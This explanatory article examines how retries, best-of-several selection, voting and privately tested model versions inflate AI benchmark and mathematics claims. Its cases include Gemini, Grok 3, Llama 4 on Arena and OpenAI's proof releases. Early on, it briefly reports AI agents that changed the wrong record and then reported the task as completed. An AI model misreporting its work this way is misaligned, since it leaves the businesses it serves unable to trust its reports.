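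But pass^k describes an agent that repeats the same task, and many businesses give an agent a different task each time. For them, pass@1 raised to the power of the number of tasks is a better guide to the chance of no failures. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as refunding part of an order, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If a company picked one of these tasks at random and had Opus do it 20 times, the chance of no failures would be 47.5%. If it picked 20 tasks at random and had Opus do each once, the chance would be 0.665^20, or about one in 3,500.

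The company might not notice the failures either, because in some failed attempts the agent changed the wrong record and then reported that it had completed the task.

### Does the gap close as models improve?

If better models succeed more consistently, hidden retries should matter less over time. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. Each of its tasks combines a short story and a table of data with a question about cause and effect, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. Sometimes the correct answer is that the data cannot settle the question. On a small exam with ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed) on yes-or-no tasks were close together and barely changed as k increased, so repeating a task hardly changed its result. For the weaker models GLM 5.3 and Qwen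 3.6, the two measures were already far apart at five attempts. Their pass@k approached Astra's, so reporting only the best of five attempts would have made all three models look similar.

Leban and colleagues also ran twelve models three times on a larger, harder exam that included 97 tasks of this kind. The twelve included both an older and a newer model from each of three companies.

| Model | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times | Gap |
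|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 63.9% | 26.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer) | 94.8% | 86.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 61.9% | 16.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (newer) | 90.7% | 81.4% | 9.3 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.7% | 73.2% | 15.5 points |
| Kimi K3 (newer) | 75.3% | 54.6% | 20.7 points |

The gap shrank for OpenAI and Anthropic but grew for Kimi, whose newer model also did worse overall. So the newer models in the table aren't always more consistent, but the results fit the idea that the gap shrinks when a model gets better at the tasks.

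On the tasks used by Li and colleagues, two models with almost the same average success rate, Astra (58.3% of attempts) and Kimi K3 (57.4%), differed greatly in consistency. Astra completed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi did so for only 17.6%, although it completed 93.9% at least once. The published standard errors imply that two attempts at the same task would have different outcomes about 7% of the time with Astra and 26% of the time with Kimi. For OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, which had a higher average of 65.4%, the figure is about 19%. Astra was therefore more predictable than its predecessor in this test without being more successful, which can happen when a model fails the same tasks every time.

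The software around the model also affects how much retries help. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the programming model Devstral-2 with two different sets of tools. With one, it solved 63.5% of the tasks at the first attempt, and allowing five attempts added 12.7 points. With the other, it solved about 35% at the first attempt, and allowing five added as much as 24.9 points. Hidden retries could therefore raise the score about twice as much with the second set of tools.

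Harder tasks can also bring back the gap between passing once and passing every time. Astra, which was steady on the yes-or-no questions in *CausalDS*, passed 36 of the 50 DNA tasks at least once but only 2 every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length, and their average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest to 52.1% on the longest. The four models that did best on the longest tasks were also the ones whose results became much more variable, while most of the weaker models failed consistently. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering-simulation tasks, and the best pass^3 was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5. As models improve, people give them harder tasks, which the models again complete only some of the time.

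A model that answers yes-or-no questions consistently may still be inconsistent on other kinds of question. Leban and colleagues also asked models for ranges that should contain the true value, and Astra's worst answers got steeply worse as the number of attempts grew. Across all the models, three-quarters of the ranges that missed the true value had the right centre but were too narrow. When asked for a single number, Astra, GLM and Qwen were all very accurate in the best of several attempts, but the errors in their worst attempts were about ten times as large.

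Even for the strongest models, the boost in apparent success from hidden retries therefore depends mainly on the task. On the harder *CausalDS* exam, showing the best of three attempts at each yes-or-no task would have raised Astra's apparent success rate from 90.4% to 94.8%. On the DNA tasks, showing the best of five would have raised it from 27.0% to 59.9%.

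## Company scores built on several attempts

Companies usually publish their own test results when they launch a model, and they decide how many attempts go into each score and which rivals' scores to print next to it. Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 caused disputes because readers mistook results built on many attempts for ordinary performance.

### Gemini's 32 samples

In December 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. In its launch material, Google compared this with a score for OpenAI's GPT-4 that came from a different procedure.

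Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes how Google got the 90.0% score. The model reasoned through each question 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, Google counted the most common one. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave when it chose the most likely token at each step. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions outside the test. It also tested GPT-4 the same way.

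| How the program chose the answer | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, always taking the top token | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Most common of 32 if enough agree, otherwise the single answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The two models were tied when each gave one answer per question, since a difference of 0.2 points is within the margin of error. GPT-4 led under a plain vote. Gemini led only under the combined rule, which Google had devised and used for the headline. Someone who read "90%" and then asked Gemini each exam question once would have seen it get 16% wrong instead of 10%.

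The combined rule is a real method, though, and it needs no answer key. To raise the score from 85% to 90%, it must have correctly answered at least 5% of all the questions where the vote was wrong. If Google had built the rule into the product, the 32 samples would have been generated internally and every customer would have benefited from them.

### A video made from still images

To make a video for the same launch, Google staff prompted Gemini by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", as Google confirmed in the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* (2023). The video made Gemini appear to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw, though it had neither heard a voice nor watched a video. The small print, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, read "latency has been reduced and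 Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity".

Google had described the method in a blog post on the same day, and a spokesperson said that the video showed real prompts and outputs. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, quotes Hsiao as calling it "completely real". A viewer could not have got the same outputs by repeating what the person in the video said, though the outputs may well have been real. In one scene, Gemini seems to invent a guessing game with a map, but according to the BBC, the user had first given it examples of a correct and an incorrect answer.

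Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* adds that Google edited together successful responses. The small print didn't mention any unsuccessful ones. If there were any, leaving them out made Google's model look better, just as selecting answers did for GPT-2 in The Economist's interview.

### Grok 3 and the vote of 64

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and marketed it as the "world's smartest AI". Its charts included results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, under a rule called cons@64 (short for "consensus"). The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer counts.

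An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared these scores with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives single-attempt scores of 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, both below o3-mini-high's 86.6%. Tech Edition (2025) reports that Grok 3 also did slightly worse than OpenAI's older o1 at a medium setting.

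Voting can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, with the rest spread across many other answers. After 64 attempts, the right answer wins the vote about 98% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, the right answer wins only about 1% of the time. So voting can help even when a model is wrong more often than right.

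Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's practice and that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. Tech Edition points out that OpenAI's charts mainly compared its own models. xAI could also say that it had published the single-attempt scores in its announcement, where a careful reader could find them. An independent researcher then drew a chart with cons@64 scores for nearly every model, which xAI's chart had lacked.

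Babuschkin's reply shows that the practice was common, but not that the comparison was fair. Taking the most common of 64 answers is a legitimate way to use a model if the user is willing to pay for them all, but the resulting score is of little use for comparison with a rival that answered once. Under either scoring rule, a small change in results could also have changed the ranking, because the two AIME papers have only 30 questions in total and the gap between Grok 3 mini and o3-mini-high amounts to one or two of them.

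### Meta's 27 private models

Google and xAI made several attempts at each question. Meta tried many versions of a model and published the score of one. It did so on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, it should win a fraction

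1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, not counting ties. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 means 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the one they liked. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 contests and asked the unnamed models to identify themselves. Twenty-seven, including "goose" and "rhea", identified themselves as Meta's, and ten as Google's. A separate leaderboard for questions about images had 16 more from Meta.

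Models can be wrong about who made them. Some of the site's own test systems replied that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to assign these by name. But Meta almost certainly tested many versions, because the site's operators confirmed that they helped it test Llama 4 before release. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

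In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in a ranking of AI models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. The ranked version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to users.

### Luck and real differences

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues put its standard deviation at about 347/√n points for n votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each copy receives 3,000 votes. By chance, some copies will score above 1,200 and others below. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the top copy will score about 1,213 on average. If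 the company publishes only that score, it gains about 13 points without improving the model.

The researchers use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of versions. It gives 16 points here, which is too high because the formula is an upper limit that overestimates when N is small.

To check the effect on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's small model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so ordinary luck was enough to separate the copies this much, which supports the researchers' point. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the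 time, so part of this gap was probably real.

Real differences between versions make the best score much higher. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 different versions raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which is inconsistent with this result.) Most of the gain is not luck, although the researchers treat all of it as bias. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the researchers' examples, the gain from choosing the best of 27 divides as follows.

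| Average result of choosing the best of 27, with 3,000 votes each | Identical versions | Different versions |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, compared with the average version | +13 | +42 |
| True quality of the chosen version, compared with the average version | 0 | +38 |
| Exaggeration due to luck | 13 | 4 |

The more the versions differ in actual quality, the less the published score exaggerates the quality of the chosen one, but the greater the company's advantage over a rival that could enter only one model. In another of the researchers' simulations, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger company this way.

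Choosing among different versions therefore benefits everyone who uses the chosen version, just as publishing a good prompt wording benefits everyone who uses it, but only if the company releases that version. If Maverick's high rank came from the conversational version, users of the public model did not get the real improvement that contributed to the rank. Nobody outside Meta and the site can say how much that improvement or luck contributed, because the scores of the other private versions are not public.

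Private testing also gives a company the visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When 70% of the data came from the site, the model won 49.9% of comparisons on a test built from similar prompts, compared with 23.5% when none did. The model had become better at pleasing this kind of judge, but its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, hardly changed.

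### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena rejected most of the criticism. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also objected that the researchers had simply picked the spread of scores in their simulation, which determines the size of the gain. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

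The objection to the simulation is fair, and the estimate of 11 points is close to the 14 or so that the bell curve gives for 50 identical versions. But the operators assume that the public gets the tested model. Also, if the site averages new votes with old ones, the new votes remove the luck only gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, an exaggeration of 13 points would still be about 8.

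The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drop the threshold of ten and treat the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. A company that shows a model on the site shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it. These rules address the problem Maverick's users had.

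The site's new rules don't let readers see how many versions a company tested. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time, but the new rules require neither.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a developer could test before a published lead stops being good evidence. The number depends on how similar the versions are. Near-copies tested on the same questions make mostly the same mistakes, so choosing the best one raises the score little. In one set of examples, 27 similar versions had the same effect as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. On Arena, where different voters judge each version,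 the scores were close to independent, so choosing the best one raises the score most.

In one analysis of public Arena votes, the top model led the second by a margin that two equally good models would produce less than 1% of the time. If the leader had been the best of 27 equally good versions, that chance could be as high as 17%. The calculation is only an illustration, since both models came from the same company. Most leads are too small to be convincing, whether or not companies hid other versions. On another leaderboard, which uses fixed exams, this was true of 391 of 394 leads over the next model.

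### Footnotes in 2026

Some scores published in 2026 come with the number of runs used to calculate them. Agentpedia lists a score of 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, with the note "pass@1 averaged over five runs". Without that note, a reader could not rule out that 85% was the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts. By that measure, a model that succeeded on only 32% of attempts would also score about 85% if all the tasks were equally hard.

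A complication that hardly existed in 2023 is that a second model may do part of the work. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request as risky, the system can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this affected about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional jobs. Testers have handled such cases in different ways:

- The testers behind Agents' Last Exam compared Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it did alone and on those where Opus had helped.
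- For the newer Fable 5.2, the same test's leaderboard leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. OpenAI pointed this out when it announced that its GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports.
- On AutomationBench, a test of office work, Fable 5 got zero wherever its safeguards stepped in, according to Vellum. Its score was 17.1%, compared with 31.4% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

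How a tester counts tasks passed to a fallback model can matter as much as the number of attempts. For example, a model might handle 80 of 100 tasks itself and get 60 right, while the fallback model gets 10 of the other 20 right. Counting the fallback's answers gives a score of 70%, which is the success rate a customer would get. Leaving those 20 tasks out gives 75%, and counting them as failures gives 60%.

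xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6, from August 2026, has a footnote that would have been useful in the earlier dispute. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* quotes it: "Third-party model scores are the best of self-reported or publicly available results." A reader who missed this would assume that xAI had run all four models in the table under the same conditions. Here the selection favours the rivals, who have the best score on seven of the ten tests. But if a rival's best published score came from a vote or from several attempts, it would still not be comparable with Grok's.

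Notes like these can also be wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model had done best at running a simulated vending business from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone who had followed the original would have paid for more computation and probably got a worse result. Later that month, Anthropic corrected its account of an engineering-design test, which had described a grading change that did not apply to the published scores.

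Headline claims tend to leave out the number of attempts. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, but not the number of runs for either. These percentages at least show that the model failed some problems, which a list of achievements doesn't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by reporting that the models designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics. The opening doesn't state how many devices failed or how many problems stayed open.

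## AI proofs in mathematics in 2026: prompts, retries and unsolved problems

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 asking AI companies how they had obtained their proofs and how many problems their models had failed to solve. In February, OpenAI published ten proof attempts but had not kept clear records of its prompts. In October, it published hundreds of results and an approximate count of the problems its model had tried.

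### First Proof, round one

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own work. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared in print or online. Anyone could try them with any AI system for a week, and then the organisers released their own proofs. According to the technology news site The Stack, the rules barred people from helping the models.

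OpenAI used a model that it was still training. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that the company posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14, and that its chief scientist thought six were probably right. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to "at least five". The organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had persuaded the company that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

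The same post described what OpenAI's staff had done to get the proofs:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After experts had commented on some of the proofs, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
- They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems they showed the best of a few attempts, which people had chosen.

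Showing the best of a few attempts is ordinary selection. A person who suggests a strategy does more than resample, because the suggestion carries information from one attempt to the next. They need not supply any mathematics, but they do have to judge which ideas are promising, which is a large part of research.

OpenAI said it asked for expansions to make the reasoning easier to check. But a request to expand a particular step also shows the model where an expert suspects a gap, and the model may then repair it. A reader of the final proof can't tell whether the first version would have passed.

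The model also changed during the test. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the post, said that it solved problems 9 and 10 at first and at least three more as its training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The score of five out of ten therefore came from a model that was improving between attempts and had some human guidance, and perhaps no single version could have achieved it alone.

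OpenAI acknowledged these weaknesses. Its chief scientist said that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", and the post described the work as a fast sprint. However, the appendix that the company added contains prompts that simulate what the staff did, rather than a transcript. The Stack reports that OpenAI later found a procedure that gave similar results without human intervention, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

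Google DeepMind also tackled the ten problems. Its agent Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs by itself, and DeepMind reportedly counted the better of two results. The commentary *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* describes a second prompt that DeepMind used for verification. If DeepMind fixed that prompt in advance and sent it after every answer, the prompt was part of the procedure, and anyone with the same system could repeat the procedure. OpenAI's staff decided what to ask after seeing an answer, which is much harder to repeat.

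The organisers did not enforce rules in this round or grade the proofs. Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that nobody could independently check that the AI systems had received no human help. The organisers therefore objected to the evidence, because even an honest account from a company could not give them full knowledge of the prompts. They decided to run the next test themselves.

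### First Proof, round two

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the new rules and results.

| | Round one, February 2026 | Round two, March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | The organisers |
| Which systems could enter | Any | Public models, or open-source programs that use them |
| Human contact during the test | Not verified | None, with near certainty |
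| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 expert referees, who did not know which system had written a proof |

Each system received ten new problems in a single file and had 24 hours to return ten proofs, with no further interaction. It ran on a cloud computer that the organisers controlled. It had to log how many tokens it used, but the organisers set no limit.

OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and supplied one prompt, which the organisers used for all ten problems. The prompt called for a complete and rigorous proof and included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Three university teams entered harnesses, which are programs that send a question to a chatbot, have another chatbot check the answer and often repeat the process several times.

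Two or three referees graded each proof. The organisers then read the referees' reports and passed any proof they rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Castelvecchi reports that the system from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH) in Zurich solved six of the ten problems. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) came second, ChatGPT without a harness third and Princeton fourth.

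Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. This counts the best of four proofs for each problem, so it is closer to a pass@4 score than to what a mathematician would get from any one system. With only ten problems, a score of six is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

AI systems can do very different amounts of work between one prompt and one answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, or about $12 each. The ETH system cost $3,186 for nine (a technical fault left it without a proof for problem 6) and generated about 40 times as many tokens. Within the ETH system, ChatGPT wrote most of the proofs, and an "advisory council" of chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vetted or improved them. From the organisers' point of view, both systems solved a problem in one shot, but the ETH system could make far more internal attempts.

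More internal attempts did not guarantee success. The UCLA system was the most expensive at $4,799 but came second. The ETH system cost $49 to run on problem 1, which it solved, and $951 on problem 4, where no system made substantial progress. Its total cost, including failures, was about $530 per solved problem.

Even in this test, ChatGPT's proof for problem 6 came from a retry, which Abouzaid and colleagues disclose in a footnote as a separate run. If the first run just crashed, the retry gave ChatGPT no advantage, since there was no weak proof to reject. Princeton's team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its system's calls to the model, so its score may understate the system's ability.

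The choice of problems put the AI systems at a disadvantage. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with a 30-minute limit. These models solved none of the ten problems used in the test, and the organisers dropped two other candidates after the trials turned up a result in the literature that nearly settled them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not part of the trials, but it is closely related to models that were, so its success rate might be higher on unscreened research problems.

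Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a similar theorem, in places line by line, and two of them did not cite it. These passes still count as first tries under strict rules, but they are better evidence that the systems can find and adapt an existing proof than that they can invent one.

The organisers also planned an informal public experiment starting on June 17. They asked participants to publish a complete transcript of their exchanges with the AI and a record of the resources used. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* welcomes this as a way to force people to be open about human involvement, but the organisers said they would not formally verify it. A transcript can also leave out earlier conversations, just as a shared chat link can.

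### August's ten solutions

First Proof used problems that people had already solved. During the summer, AI companies moved on to unsolved problems and could choose which successes to announce. On August 1, OpenAI announced that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that there was "no news" of how many other problems had cost $2,000 without being solved.

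TheHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the social network Mastodon, quoted a blog post from August 23 according to which the OpenAI team had tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". This figure is hearsay from unnamed insiders. If it were correct, the team would have solved 2% of the problems it tried. If each failure had also cost about $2,000, the company would have spent roughly $100,000 for every solution it announced.

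The mathematician Terence Tao, who also worked on UCLA's entry to First Proof, raised the problem of incomplete reporting in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote his remark that "successes are announced and failures are not" and compare this to a numerator without a denominator. Tao also complained that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance, and that a solution may draw on published work.

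Adamczewski and Bloom addressed this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open, he chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models then had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

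A difference of two successes to none is too small to rank the models. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model that fails 68 times out of 68 could still have a true success rate of about 4%. The test also required a computer-checkable proof, so a model that found a correct argument but could not write it in that form got no credit. Still, the 3% success rate is a better guide to what a user would get from GPT-6 Astra on a hard Erdős problem than any list of solved problems.

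Successes can also be hard to count. Adamczewski and Bloom describe earlier work in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Some problems have several parts or versions, so the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those.

### What the mathematicians asked for

On September 21, OpenAI announced in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it had not yet released the solutions. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, whose members are unpaid. AGMAI's own *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin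 Hairer, Edward Witten and the First Proof organiser Nikhil Srivastava.

The group, AGMAI, asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. In its September 29 recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It then lists what companies should publish if they do so anyway, and two of these requests directly concern hidden retries.

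The first is that, for each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The group also encouraged companies to release the model's original, unedited output.

The second concerns the whole set of problems. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve. Without the condition about difficulty, a company could leave many hopeless problems out of the count or add many easy ones to its successes.

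Google DeepMind has proposed another kind of record, a card for each AI-assisted result describing how people and the model interacted. With such cards, readers could have answered most of the questions about OpenAI's first-round proofs, such as which ones followed a suggestion from the staff. But the cards would cover only problems that produced a result, so a count of failures would still be needed.

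### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on GitHub. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that they form 372 sets of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on AGMAI's recommendations. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. The table compares AGMAI's requests with what OpenAI published.

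| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results |
| Time and cost for each result | Estimates of computing power, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried in total |
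| Proofs that a computer can check, as far as possible | Complete for 42% of the problems by October 10 |

The biggest improvement in disclosure since August was the number of problems tried. OpenAI's announcement mentions "statistics about the number of attempted problems" without giving the number, but The Express Tribune and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) both attribute a figure of about 4,000 to the company. That makes the success rate 372 out of about 4,000, or about 9%.

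That 9% includes partial successes. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions gives about 234 out of 4,000, or 6%. By October 10 OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change the rate much. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

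The 4,000 is the number of problems, and the model may have made more attempts than that. Some of the 372 sets contain alternative proofs of the same result, so the model either worked on some problems more than once or produced several proofs in one run. If it had made three attempts at every problem, the 9% would be a pass@3. The pass@1 could then be as low as 3%, with only one of the three attempts succeeding on each solved problem.

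The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". That goes too far, given the 4,000 figure. Marcus's stronger objection was that OpenAI had not explained its procedure, so outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or through repeated rounds of checking and correction.

### One prompt each, for 4,000 problems

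Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. Dent (2026) writes "most" instead of "almost all" in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If the claim is true, OpenAI's staff did little of the resampling and rewording that made the first round of First Proof hard to interpret.

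But a company can send one prompt per problem and still show only the problems its model solved. With 4,000 problems and a success rate of 9%, it will have about 370 results, and it can truthfully say that each came from one prompt. Someone who reads only those results will get the impression that the model succeeds every time. A mathematician who then gives the model a similar problem has a 9% chance of a result and a 6% chance of a full solution. In this case OpenAI published the number readers need to correct that impression, but a news story about one famous theorem may easily leave it out.

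Retrying one problem up to 4,000 times until the model succeeds shows that it can solve that problem, however rarely, whereas selecting the successes from 4,000 problems tried once each shows which ones suit the model. The 9% success rate could mean that the model is highly reliable on the 372 problems it solved and useless on the rest, or that it has a 9% chance on every problem. Running the whole list a second time would distinguish these cases by showing whether the model solves the same problems again.

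The success rate also depends on which problems the company puts on its list. Suppose a model solves 30% of one kind of problem and 2% of all others. On a list with 1,000 problems of the first kind and 3,000 others, it solves 360, or 9%. If the company had left out the 3,000, it would report 30% for the same model. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different choice of problems could explain that gap without any change in the model.

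The success rate may be uneven across problems. Leech and colleagues report that the release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rate as most important. That is 18%, twice the overall rate, and the true figure is higher if OpenAI did not try all 500. But important problems are not necessarily difficult, and well-known ones may have more published partial results for a model to build on.

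Retries can also happen within a single run. The average October result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In the second round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 39 minutes per problem, so the October results needed several times as much work, though the versions may not be comparable. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. With that much computation, an agent could abandon many approaches before finding one that works, and readers can't tell how many from a report of "one prompt".

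Marcus's question about the procedure matters because hidden attempts help much more if the agent can run a proof checker while it works. Outsiders could not repeat the procedure to find out, since OpenAI had not released the model when it published the results.

The three-hour average covers only the published results. If each failure took as much computing as a success, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for every result it published. Failures could have taken longer, since an agent can stop once it solves a problem, or less time, if OpenAI cut off hopeless attempts.

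The best-known results may be the least typical. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Slashdot quotes *Scientific American* as reporting that 10,000 agents worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing power. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI stated that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it required far more than three hours of computing. Readers of a news story that mentioned both this proof and "one prompt" could easily connect the two by mistake.

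### Why a checked proof stands however many attempts it took

For many of its results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A person or model states the theorem in Lean and then writes the argument. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel doesn't use any information about where the proof came from, so a proof that passes is equally valid whether it was a model's first output or its ten-thousandth.

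Lean therefore comes close to the perfect checker of the earlier example, whose accepted answers are all right whatever the success rate.

Human reviewers miss some errors, so a model's success rate affects how far a reader should trust its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Suppose a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems and gets 300 right, and its reviewers accept every correct proof and catch 98% of the wrong ones. They will accept 300 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the published proofs will be wrong.

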